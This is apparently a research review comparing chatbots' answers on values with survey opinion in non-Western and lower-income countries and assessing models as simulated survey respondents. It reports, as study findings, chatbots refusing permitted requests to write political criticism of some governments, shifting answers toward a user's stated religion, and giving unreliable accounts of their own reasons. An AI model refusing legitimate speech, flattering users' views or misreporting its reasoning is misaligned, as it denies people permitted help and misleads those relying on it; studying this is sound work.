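According to Qi and colleagues, Boelaert and colleagues (2024) argue in "Machine bias" that models have their own peculiar way of answering, which does not match that of any population. If this is right, it would be a mistake to describe a chatbot as having American or WEIRD values.

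Durmus and colleagues' model matched neither American nor Russian opinion when they asked it whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of both Americans and Russians called it unacceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.8%. It gave "depends on the situation" 67%.

Even the best matches between models and countries are not very close. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States, whereas two random halves of a large national sample should score about 0.98 or higher with each other. The model was therefore at least five times as far from Americans as chance would explain. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5 and Aya 23 did not beat the world average in any of the 66 countries. Liu and colleagues also found that the models' answers were fairly similar to one another, as one would expect if they shared a machine-like way of answering.

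But the order of countries is quite consistent, which it should not be if the models simply had a peculiar way of answering. Egypt and Libya are near the bottom for models from different developers, and Libya is also near the bottom on Tao and colleagues' map, which uses different questions and a different measure. The ten models in Wightman and colleagues' study ranged from 0.581 to 0.745 in overall agreement with Europeans, yet their patterns across social groups were similar.

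Both sides can be right, because a model can be closer to one public than to any other and still not be close to it. If most models' answers are more secular and favor self-expression more than those of Western publics, as The Economist's map suggests, they will be closest to the answers of the publics that rank highest on both, such as Swedes, without matching them. They will be furthest from those of publics at the opposite end, which include many in lower-income countries. "American values" is therefore a poor description of what a chatbot expresses, but there is strong evidence that chatbots are further from Egyptian opinion than from American opinion.

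## The questions on which they differ most, and whether the difference is a fault

Chatbots' answers differ most from those of people in lower-income and conservative countries on sexuality, marriage and violence against women, and seem to be closer on general questions about government. Chatbots sometimes express more trust in the authorities than the public does.

### Subject by subject

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, looked for the World Values Survey questions on which five older models came closest to WEIRD publics. They took one question from each of five themes and, for each, named the public that differed most from GPT-3.5, so these publics are extreme cases. The table combines four of their examples with two results from earlier sections. Iraq, Libya, Turkey and Russia are not lower-income countries.

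| Question | Model's answer | A closer public | More distant publics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the law recognise same-sex marriage? | Yes, every time (ChatGPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash) | Sweden: 92% in favour | Nigeria: 2% |
| Can a man be justified in beating his wife? | Never (GPT-3.5) | New Zealand: 91% "never" | Tajikistan: 23% |
| Does immigration strengthen cultural diversity? | Agree (GPT-3.5) | Netherlands: 71% agree | Iraq: 19% |
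| Does a strong economy matter more than a good democracy? | A 1.35% chance of choosing the economy (Anthropic's 2023 model) | United States: 41% chose the economy | Turkey: 49%; Russia: 83% |
| How much confidence do you have in the police? | "Quite a lot" (GPT-3.5) | Germany: 60% "quite a lot" | Libya: 31% |
| How much confidence do you have in the World Health Organization? | "Quite a lot" (GPT-3.5) | Canada: 50% "quite a lot" | Morocco: 24% |

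Chatbots and the public probably differ most on homosexuality, since very few Nigerians or Moroccans call it justifiable and chatbots that answer the question usually lean towards saying it is.

Divorce is a milder case. Few Nigerians call it justifiable, but only 55% call it morally unacceptable, so a chatbot that treats it as acceptable is at odds with about half the country.

On abortion, chatbots often differ from the public by refusing to answer. Several of the models that Haslett and colleagues tested always refused at least one question, such as the one on abortion. Some refused less often when told they were Chinese or American, so the researchers had to leave out only three models instead of five. PaLM's strict answer on abortion also does not fit the simple view that chatbots are liberal.

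GPT-3.5 rejected wife-beating outright, but it agreed that men should be the ones to provide for the family and that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. According to Zhou and colleagues, Zimbabweans were the most likely to agree that men should provide, and Kenyans were the most likely to agree that a man should know his partner's whereabouts. A single score for "women's rights" would hide that the model answered like New Zealanders on violence and like Zimbabweans on breadwinning.

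Questions about authority follow a different pattern. GPT-3.5 expressed "quite a lot" of confidence in the police, while 48% of Libyans had little or no confidence in their country's governmental organisations. The chatbot was more trusting even though Libya is a conservative country, presumably because Germans and Canadians have had better experiences with their police. It is hard to say what a good answer would be, since a chatbot has no country whose police it could judge.

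There is less evidence about obedience and national pride. In Haslett and colleagues' study, Chinese respondents gave high ratings to statements about loyalty, such as that children should learn to be loyal to their country, whereas the models' answers, like those of Americans, put care first. This suggests a difference in priorities, but China is not a lower-income country, and loyalty is only part of national pride.

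Economic policy is the least studied of these subjects. Röttger and colleagues found that two models leaned left on the Political Compass Test, but did not compare the models' answers with public opinion anywhere. The table's question about democracy and the economy is only loosely about policy.

Models and people also agree about a good deal. Haslett and colleagues compared models with individual respondents on the 19 World Values Survey questions about what can be justified. The average similarity was 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical priorities. The models and respondents therefore shared some sense of which acts are worse than others, but the models agreed much less with Chinese respondents than with Americans.

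### Religion in twelve Asian countries and territories

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do worse on religion than on other subjects. It used three Pew Research Center surveys on religion, covering India, Sri Lanka, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Viet Nam, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Translators prepared the questions in local languages, and the study compared the probability that a model gave each answer with the weighted share of people who chose it.

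GPT-4o mini had an alignment score of 0.952 on non-religious questions and 0.902 on religious ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.946 and 0.899. For both models, the average distance from public opinion was roughly twice as large on religious questions, at about 0.10 compared with 0.05.

Other figures in the same study make the result less convincing. The researchers counted a question as religious only if its text contained "religion" or "religious". All three surveys were about religion, so questions about God or the afterlife could easily have been counted as non-religious.

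A finer breakdown also shows that the models did not always score lowest on religion. GPT-4o mini scored lower on questions that mentioned characteristics such as age, income or language (0.888) than on religion. It scored 0.952 on government and politics and 0.928 on other non-religious questions. Gemini scored 0.895 on that last group, slightly below its score on religion. The headline scores for non-religious questions, 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.946 for Gemini, are too high to be averages of these groups, so they may cover politics alone.

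The other two measures hardly changed between religious and non-religious questions, and both put Gemini slightly closer to the public on religion. These two models probably match Asian opinion better on politics than on religion, but the study does not show that religion is their weakest subject.

Three small open models did much worse. On religious questions in English, the Jensen–Shannon measure, where 1 means no overlap, was 0.47 for a Gemma model in Sri Lanka, 0.53 for a Mistral model in South Korea and 0.88 for a tiny Llama model in Taiwan. Results for GPT or Gemini may therefore not apply to a small model that a company chooses to save money.

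Shankar and colleagues also tested how models portray religious groups in India. They showed GPT-4o mini favourable and unfavourable scenarios about each group, asked which were more plausible, and converted the choices into chess-style ratings. For Shia Muslims, the unfavourable scenarios rated 28.9 points higher than the favourable ones. The difference was 23.3 points for Sunnis, 16.8 for Jains and 16.5 for Parsis. For Hindus, Sikhs and Christians, the favourable scenarios rated higher.

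Sikhs and Christians are also minorities in India, so the model was not simply biased against minorities. The differences are also modest. In chess, a player rated 29 points above an opponent can expect to score about 54% of the points. Even so, an alignment score would not reveal these differences.

### Would a closer match be an improvement?

If a developer moved GPT-3.5 towards Tajik opinion on wife-beating, its alignment score with Tajikistan would rise and its advice would become more dangerous. Zhou and colleagues tested whether this problem occurs more widely. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Qwen and BLOOM (an open model trained on 46 languages) answer World Values Survey questions. Three models then checked whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of the regional charters for Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. An answer counted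 as a violation if at least two of the three flagged it.

| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

BLOOM and Qwen were the least WEIRD models in the study, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that such models were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violate human rights. The table supports this only weakly. BLOOM did worst under the Universal Declaration but second best under the Arab charter, while GPT-3.5, one of the most WEIRD models, did worst under the Southeast Asian one. GPT-4 did best under all four documents, perhaps because it was a more capable model with more safety training. Five models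 are too few to separate the effects of capability and safety training from the effect of being less WEIRD.

The counting is also questionable. One answer counted as a violation was that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often". Someone who says this is reporting a violation, not approving of one. The three judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so these models partly judged themselves, although their verdicts matched human ones on 91% of the 150 answers the researchers checked.

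The individual answers are better evidence than the totals on whether a difference from public opinion is a fault. Llama 3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, a view that was most common in Zimbabwe. Training a chatbot to match Zimbabwean opinion on every question would make it express such views more often.

Chatbots can also shift towards a public's opinions without being trained to match them. Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*, sent ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard eight hostile statements, such as "being gay is wrong" and "gay people should not have equal rights". In some versions, the user also claimed to be a conservative Muslim or an Orthodox Christian, or to live in Saudi Arabia or Russia. The researchers sent each version to each chatbot ten times and coded the 800 replies by hand. The table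 shows the percentage of words that openly supported LGBTQ+ people.

| What the user mentioned | ChatGPT 3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 54% |
| Being a conservative Muslim | 8% | 28% |
| Being an Orthodox Christian | 8% | 28% |
| Living in Saudi Arabia | 9% | 53% |
| Living in Russia | 11% | 54% |

Both chatbots became less supportive when the user mentioned a religion, but neither became hostile. Open support for anti-LGBTQ+ views made up less than 2% of the words in every version. The chatbots mostly replaced supportive passages with neutral ones, such as explanations of why some believers object to homosexuality.

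Mentioning a country had little effect on Bard's percentages, but its replies grew longer, so a user in Russia received about 70% more supportive text than one who mentioned nothing. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that people more often discuss countries in terms of human rights and religions in terms of values. Both chatbots are long out of date, and the users had already stated a hostile view, so the study is weak evidence of how a current chatbot would answer a neutral question from a Saudi user. It does show that a chatbot can adapt to a user's religion without adapting to their country, and few people would choose that as a policy.

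### What a chatbot should reflect

One position is that a chatbot in Nigeria should reflect what most Nigerians think. Haslett and colleagues note that the people who run American AI companies decide what counts as harm or help for hundreds of millions of users. Those decisions may influence what users believe. Vicsek and colleagues cite a study in which conversations with GPT-3 changed people's views on climate change and the Black Lives Matter movement. Nigerians never agreed to let a company in California influence their views on marriage, and many would resent it.

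But the person asking may not belong to the majority. If a gay Nigerian asked whether there was something wrong with him, a chatbot that matched majority opinion would tell him what 96% of his compatriots believe. Giving different answers in proportion to public opinion would not solve this, because each user gets only one reply. A chatbot that reproduced Tajik opinion in this way would tell fewer than one woman in four that her husband is never justified in beating her.

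Supporters of matching public opinion could reply that a chatbot should follow the majority only on harmless matters. According to Vicsek and colleagues, people who call for cultural sensitivity often use examples like dinner times and tipping. Following the majority only on such matters is sensible, but it leaves out many of the subjects on which chatbots and the public differ most.

Minorities can also be more conservative than the majority. Wightman and colleagues found that chatbots agreed less with Muslims in Europe than with Protestants, so making a chatbot agree more with the Swedish majority could make it agree even less with Swedish Muslims. In Nigeria, a national average may represent neither Muslims nor Christians well.

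Vicsek and colleagues argue that a chatbot should respect a culture's beliefs only as long as they do not lead to human rights violations. Critics say that human rights are really Western morality. One reply is that Asian, Arab and African governments have adopted their own human rights charters, which share many principles with the Universal Declaration. Vicsek and colleagues also cite the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who argues that human rights grew out of modern markets and states rather than Western culture, and that Western countries did not respect them either until they modernised.

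This reply is more convincing on wife-beating than on homosexuality. None of the four documents that Zhou and colleagues used mentions sexual orientation. United Nations human rights bodies interpret the general ban on discrimination as covering it, but many governments reject that interpretation. Human rights also offer little guidance on whether divorce or sex before marriage is morally wrong, as opposed to whether the state may punish it. They can rule out some answers but leave many of the survey's questions open.

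A chatbot could instead present several views and let users decide. A devout Nigerian and a secular one could both find such a reply useful without having to accept the developer's opinion. But this approach can create false balance. A woman whose husband beats her does not need to hear the arguments in his favour. A chatbot may also call for balance whatever the user says. When Vicsek and colleagues sent ChatGPT 3.5 statements supporting LGBTQ+ rights, it recommended respect for diverse opinions, just as it had in response to hostile statements.

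Developers can reduce this danger by having chatbots present several views only on questions about which reasonable people disagree. Someone still has to decide which questions those are, and many Swedes would disagree with many Nigerians about whether homosexuality is one of them.

Declining to take a side is simpler. It avoids preaching, and people accept the same reticence from a doctor or a bank clerk. A chatbot that declines to say whether divorce is wrong can still explain how to get one, what it costs and how other people in the same position have dealt with their families. Declining therefore need not leave users without help on subjects where they often have nobody else to ask. It works less well when users ask whether violence is acceptable, because they may take silence as permission.

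Finally, a chatbot could follow each user's own views, giving religious advice to religious people and secular advice to secular people. This protects minorities better than following the national majority does, because it treats people as individuals. But it can also turn into flattery, and the chatbot would agree with a husband who believes he is allowed to beat his wife.

Another problem is that chatbots have to guess what users believe. A gay Muslim who mentioned his religion to Bard might have received less support than one who did not, even though he probably needed it more. Relying on the beliefs users express would be safer than relying on their nationality or religion. But a chatbot that did so could still agree with the violent husband, so this approach also needs a limit.

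The most defensible policy seems to be for chatbots in every country to present several views or follow the user's own, except where doing so would conflict with protecting people from serious harm. By that standard, the distance between GPT-3.5 and Tajik opinion on wife-beating is not a fault. The distance between a chatbot and Nigerian opinion on divorce could be one, especially if the chatbot writes as though no reasonable person could disagree. Homosexuality remains the hardest case, because people disagree about whether the exception for serious harm should apply to it.

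### What users want and what developers have written

Surveys of opinion on divorce do not show whether people want a chatbot to share their opinion, since someone could think divorce wrong and still prefer a chatbot that gives no opinion on it. In the PRISM project, published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to asking what people want from AI. They had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. The ranking of the models depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted, so a developer that relies on raters from one country may build a chatbot that people elsewhere like less.

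Developers' written rules for their models combine several of the positions above. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec said that models should generally explain the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives that bear on an ethical question without taking a stance, but should clearly call fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, wrong. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones.

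Neither document requires a chatbot to adopt the majority view in the user's country. Both leave room for judgement about which questions are contested, and Swedes and Nigerians are most likely to differ on that judgement.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that models go further in reflecting local values. Vicsek and colleagues quote a January 2024 interview in which he said that a model should never endorse killing gay people, even if a country demanded it. But he thought it should be able to express some views about gay people that another culture might hold, even though he personally disagreed with them. He did not say who would speak for that culture, and a government and its people may disagree.

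### A government's position is not public opinion

Chatbots can differ greatly from a country's public on moral questions and still behave as the country's government would like. The evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content. In March 2026, the Board's researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

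For each place, the researchers chose four targets, such as the leader by name and the government in general. They asked the chatbots for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, three yes-or-no opinions, and two texts that justified or joked about violence. With five repetitions, they collected 13,524 usable replies. They sent all the questions in English from Australia, so no local law applied to the user.

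The models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles all five times it was asked for each, but refused all five requests for each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. Across all targets, it refused 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast never refused. The figures for several Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models are less certain, because the study's text and its separate table on Taiwan give different numbers.

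There are possible explanations besides the law. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, mainly because of the two Claude models. Perhaps models treat anything connected with a tense international dispute as sensitive. The training data may also include text shaped by governments, a possibility that ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) discusses. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the Thai king, it mentioned Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, but the Oversight Board warns that the reasons models give for their behaviour are unreliable.

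The models refused 41% of requests for a yes-or-no opinion, whether the government was restrictive or permissive. When they did answer, they were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments than permissive ones. But they were also less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest against a restrictive government, often because of the risk to the protester. A refusal to write a protest flyer may reflect the same concern, although a user in Australia would be in little danger.

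The study did not compare the models with public opinion, so these results don't show what Thais or Cambodians want. Cambodia was also the only lower-income country in it. Ordinary surveys would not easily fill the gap, because people may be afraid to criticise a king to an interviewer, and in some countries interviewers don't ask such questions. Haslett and colleagues note that the World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to some of its questions, including those about political regimes, so nobody can use it to check whether a chatbot that avoids criticising the Chinese government is closer to the Chinese public or only to the state.

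## Whether models can report what these publics think

A chatbot whose default answers are far from Nigerian opinion could still estimate that opinion well when asked. Accurate simulated answers would be especially useful in countries that surveys rarely reach. Models capture some large differences between countries, but they are generally less accurate about poorer ones. A model can also estimate a country's average answer well but be wrong about how much its people disagree.

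### Support for climate action in 125 countries

The most encouraging evidence comes from a preregistered study, meaning the researchers recorded their main plan before collecting the data. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used Gallup World Poll interviews with 129,902 people in 125 countries. Interviewers asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would. People underestimated the share willing to give by 29 percentage points on average, and by 28 points in Nigeria.

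The researchers asked four models to estimate people's beliefs about others, which is harder than estimating what those people would do themselves. The first prompts gave only the country's name. Later prompts added facts about the country. The most useful fact was the survey's own figure for how many people were willing to pay.

| Model | Average error, country name only | Average error, with the survey's figure for willingness |
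|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 points | 5.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 points | 5.4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 points | 13.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 points | 14.9 points |

The extra figure made GPT's and Gemini's estimates less accurate because they gave it too much weight. Given all the available facts, Claude was off by 4.6 points, about the same as an ordinary regression fitted to data from other countries (4.8 points).

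Even crude estimates can produce errors this small, because beliefs about others do not vary enormously between countries. The regression explained nearly 60% of the variation and missed by 4.8 points, which implies that using the world average for every country would miss by roughly 7. Claude's estimates from country names alone were therefore no better than that average. Its better estimates required a figure that a pollster would have only after running a survey. Swapping the country names while keeping the other facts hardly changed the errors, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the supplied figures rather than on knowledge of each country.

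All four models made larger errors in poorer countries and in countries where fewer people are online. Income per head accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in errors, depending on the model, and internet use for 8% to 24%. Powdthavee and Geiger tested income and internet use separately, so it isn't clear which matters more. Most of the variation has some other cause, and a model can still estimate opinion in a particular poor country well.

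### Moral values in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate statements about the same six moral values, including care and purity, that Haslett and colleagues studied. They repeated each question ten times and compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*).

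The models overestimated how strongly Americans, Canadians and Australians endorsed these values overall, and underestimated how strongly Nigerians, Moroccans and Indonesians did. They overestimated support for care, particularly in Western countries, and underestimated support for purity in most countries. The errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models were not simply exaggerating how traditional religious countries are, because that would have made their purity estimates too high.

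The pattern held up in further tests. Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic and Urdu, and the models still underestimated non-Western publics when asked in those languages. A different moral questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, gave similar results.

The human answers also have weaknesses. The main survey was online and adjusted for age and sex, but its respondents may still have been more educated and better connected than others in their countries. If such people care less about purity, the models' error on purity is larger than it appears. People in some countries may also give high ratings to almost any statement. A model could then underestimate every moral value there and still rank the values correctly.

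The comparison is also between Western and non-Western countries rather than rich and poor ones, and Indonesia is not a lower-income country. Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) found a similar divide. They compared 20 models with World Values Survey (WVS) answers on 19 moral topics in 55 countries, and with a smaller set of Pew questions. The best models' ratings correlated with the WVS answers at about 0.90, but the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones.

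### Two tests from 2024

An earlier study came closer to testing lower-income countries directly. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, chose 21 country-language pairs, such as Kenya and Swahili, and 94 WVS questions. They told GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo to answer as a citizen of the country, in its language, and compared the average of three replies with the public's average answer. The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most. Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan were among the worst cases.

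Kazemi and colleagues counted an estimate as an error if it differed from the public's average rating by at least half of that average. If the average was 2 out of 10, an estimate of 3 was an error, but if the average was 8, the estimate had to be as low as 4. This rule is much stricter for publics that give low ratings, as conservative publics do when asked whether divorce or homosexuality is justifiable, so it probably exaggerates the errors in those countries. The Nigerian result covers only people interviewed in Hausa, who live mostly in the largely Muslim north.

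GPT-4o did better than the older GPT-4-turbo in languages with few websites. Its error rate in those languages was 10 percentage points lower relative to the other languages than GPT-4-turbo's, although part of that difference arose because GPT-4o did worse in some widely used languages, including American English.

Another experiment from 2024 had GPT-3.5 Turbo guess whether individuals would put the environment or economic growth first. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.24 in the United States, 0.02 in Japan and 0.01 in South Africa. None of the six countries tested was lower-income.

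### Simulating people one at a time

Researchers can describe real survey respondents to a model, have it answer as each of them, and add up the answers, instead of asking it for a national average. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* did this with the Global Preference Survey, which measures people's patience, trust, generosity and willingness to take risks, and how readily they return favours or punish unfairness. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models answered as about 70,000 of the original respondents in 74 countries. Each prompt, usually in the local language, gave the person's age, sex, region and view of their own cognitive skills.

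The models were reasonably good at reproducing differences between kinds of people but poor at reproducing differences between countries. The simulated answers showed the same pattern as the real ones in 77% of comparisons by age, sex or cognitive skill, but in only 50% of comparisons between countries with different cultures. They would therefore be of little use to a pollster who wants to know how Ugandans differ from Swedes.

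The simulation included several of the poorest countries, such as Malawi, Uganda and Afghanistan, which are missing from wave 7 of the WVS. Its answers matched individuals' real answers slightly better in richer countries. The difference was statistically clear, but tenfold higher income per head went with a correlation between simulated and real answers that was at most about 0.02 higher. The simulation used only the most common interview language in each country, which helps explain why it covered fewer than half of the survey's respondents in Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe.

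Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared this kind of simulation with a table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 WVS questions from 63 countries. The models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. But the table had the advantage of real answers from the same countries, which aren't available for a country without a survey.

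The models also exaggerated how much a person's background determines their opinions. In the United States, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. In a lower-income country, the same fault could lead a pollster to wrongly conclude that villagers and city dwellers are deeply divided. The larger models were no better in this respect than the smallest one.

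A country can look easy or hard to simulate depending on the method. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, used a survey about family life in 32 countries, of which only India is now lower-income. India and South Africa were among the five countries with the largest errors when Llama 3.3 answered as 500 people from each country, but among the five with the smallest when it estimated national averages directly. People in these two countries may disagree more with one another, which would make individuals harder to predict but not the average.

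### The right average and the wrong spread

Suppose a pollster asks people to rate divorce from 1 ("never justifiable") to 5 ("always justifiable"), and a model estimates the results.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 40% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| The model's estimate | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The model's estimate leaves out three quarters of the people who say "never" and everyone who says "always", which makes a divided country look moderate. A study that compared only averages would still record the estimate as perfect. Its alignment score is 0.80, lower than the 0.925 that an even spread of answers would score with no knowledge of the country.

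This mistake is common when researchers treat a model's repeated replies as a sample of the public. Dillion and colleagues, like Meister and colleagues earlier, found that it works better to ask the model directly for the spread of opinion. The model can give percentages, or it can estimate the average and standard deviation, from which the researcher calculates a distribution. In a test on American moral judgements, asking for percentages was among the best methods for GPT-5. The smaller Qwen3-32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of 144 scenarios and did better when it estimated the average and standard deviation. But that method assumes that opinion has a single peak, so it would not reproduce the divided public in the table even if both estimates were right.

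### Why the findings differ

Results differ partly because the studies cover different subjects. A cautious guess about climate attitudes is rarely far off, while models seem to misjudge views on purity in many countries. Even studies of trust have produced opposite results. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) simulated a Chilean survey and reached an accuracy above 0.90 on the trust questions, but results were much more uneven across the survey as a whole. In the simulated Global Preference Survey, trust was simulated worst of the six preferences, and people whom the models rated as more trusting tended to be more trusting in only about half of countries. These results may not conflict, because high accuracy is easier to reach on a question that most people answer the same way.

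Newer models have improved on some tests, as GPT-4o did in less common languages. Most of the evidence on lower-income countries comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well estimate national averages better. There is less reason to expect them to simulate individuals better, since more capable models did no better in tests by Chen and colleagues.

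Models may also have memorised WVS results. They could not have memorised the results of the family survey that Dillion and colleagues used, because it came out in August 2025, after both models tested on it had been trained. GPT-4.1's estimates of national averages correlated with the family survey's results at 0.60, well below the 0.90 that the best models reached on the WVS. The questions and models differed, so memorisation is only one possible explanation for the gap. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how well models can estimate opinions that nobody has published yet.

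### What a pollster could use simulated answers for

A pollster in Uganda could safely use a model before the interviews begin. Dillion and colleagues found that models can predict which questions people will find confusing, although they tested this only on Americans. A model could also suggest which topics to include in a short questionnaire. Powdthavee and Geiger propose using estimates to decide where to send interviewers, with more going to places where few people are online or where the local language is rare on the internet.

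Using the model to plan the sample is riskier. The number of interviews needed for a precise average depends on how much people disagree. A pollster who relied on the model's spread in the divorce example would interview fewer than a third of the people needed.

Pollsters should not publish simulated answers as findings about Ugandans or use them to compare small groups. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that simulated answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions. Earlier work reviewed in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that training a model on survey results can reduce its errors, even for countries left out of the training. Pollsters would still have to check the model's answers against those of real people.

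A useful check needs new answers from a random sample, including people who are offline and people who speak minority languages. About 400 interviews would give each national percentage a margin of error of roughly 5 points at best. Comparing villagers with city dwellers would take several hundred interviews in each group. The questions should cover the subjects the pollster wants to estimate later, because accuracy on climate is weak evidence of accuracy on marriage. The pollster should record the model's estimates before seeing the answers. The pollster should not rely on the model's confidence to identify its mistakes, since Dillion and colleagues found it to be a poor guide to accuracy.

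The pollster should then compare the model's errors with those from a simpler guess, such as the last Ugandan survey or a recent figure from Kenya. If the model is no more accurate, there is no reason to use it.

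## Why the answers lean the way they do

Pretraining and post-training could each move a chatbot's answers away from Nigerian opinion. To measure how much each contributes, researchers need an experiment that changes one and keeps everything else the same.

| Possible cause | Test that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Too little text from a country | Give a model more of that text and change nothing else |
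| Government control of the press | Add state-written articles to one copy of a model and other articles to another copy |
| Post-training as a whole | Question the same model before and after it |
| The people who rate answers | Train copies of one model on ratings from different countries |
| The developer's written rules | Train copies of one model under different rules |
| Other models' replies in the training data | Train copies of one model with and without those replies |

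Researchers have run versions of the first three tests. For the others, the evidence is mostly indirect.

### Too little text, or unusual writers

English accounts for a little under half of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba each account for far less than 0.1%, although tens of millions of people speak each of them. Nigerians also write a great deal in English, but there is far more American and British text.

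Most people in the poorest countries are still offline, and those who post online tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. Even a model trained on everything Nigerians publish could give a skewed picture of Nigerian opinion.

In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how training text affects models' answers. They had four models answer 30 World Values Survey questions as each of 303 Egyptian and 303 American survey respondents, matched on sex, age, class, education and marital status. They left out cases where the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer. A model would score 100 if it always gave the real person's answer, and near misses earned partial credit.

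| Model | Main training languages | Egyptians, asked in English | Egyptians, asked in Arabic | Americans, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | English | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 |
| AceGPT | English, then Arabic and English | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| mT0 | A more balanced mix | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | English | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 |

The first two rows are the most informative, because AceGPT is Llama 2 with further training. That training raised the match with Egyptians by about 5 points when the questions were in Arabic, but not when they were in English. It also lowered the match with Americans by about 9 points, though AceGPT still matched Americans better than Egyptians. Its developers also adapted its post-training to Arabic speakers, so the gain may not come from the training text alone. mT0, which was trained on a balanced mix of languages, matched Egyptians no better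 than Llama 2 did.

More text from a country therefore seems to help somewhat, mainly in that country's language. But the test used old models and simulated answers, so it shows more about what the models could reproduce than about their default answers.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the models' answers better matched those of people with more education and a higher social class. This may be because such people write more of the web, but the pattern could also come from post-training.

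### Text shaped by governments

In countries without a free press, the government influences much of the text available for training. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces this influence from Chinese newspapers to commercial chatbots.

Researchers first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents with passages that overlapped heavily with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million such documents, 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of this material by blocking those sites.

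The researchers then gave copies of Llama 2 extra pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents, which were scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web text. Each copy then went through standard post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

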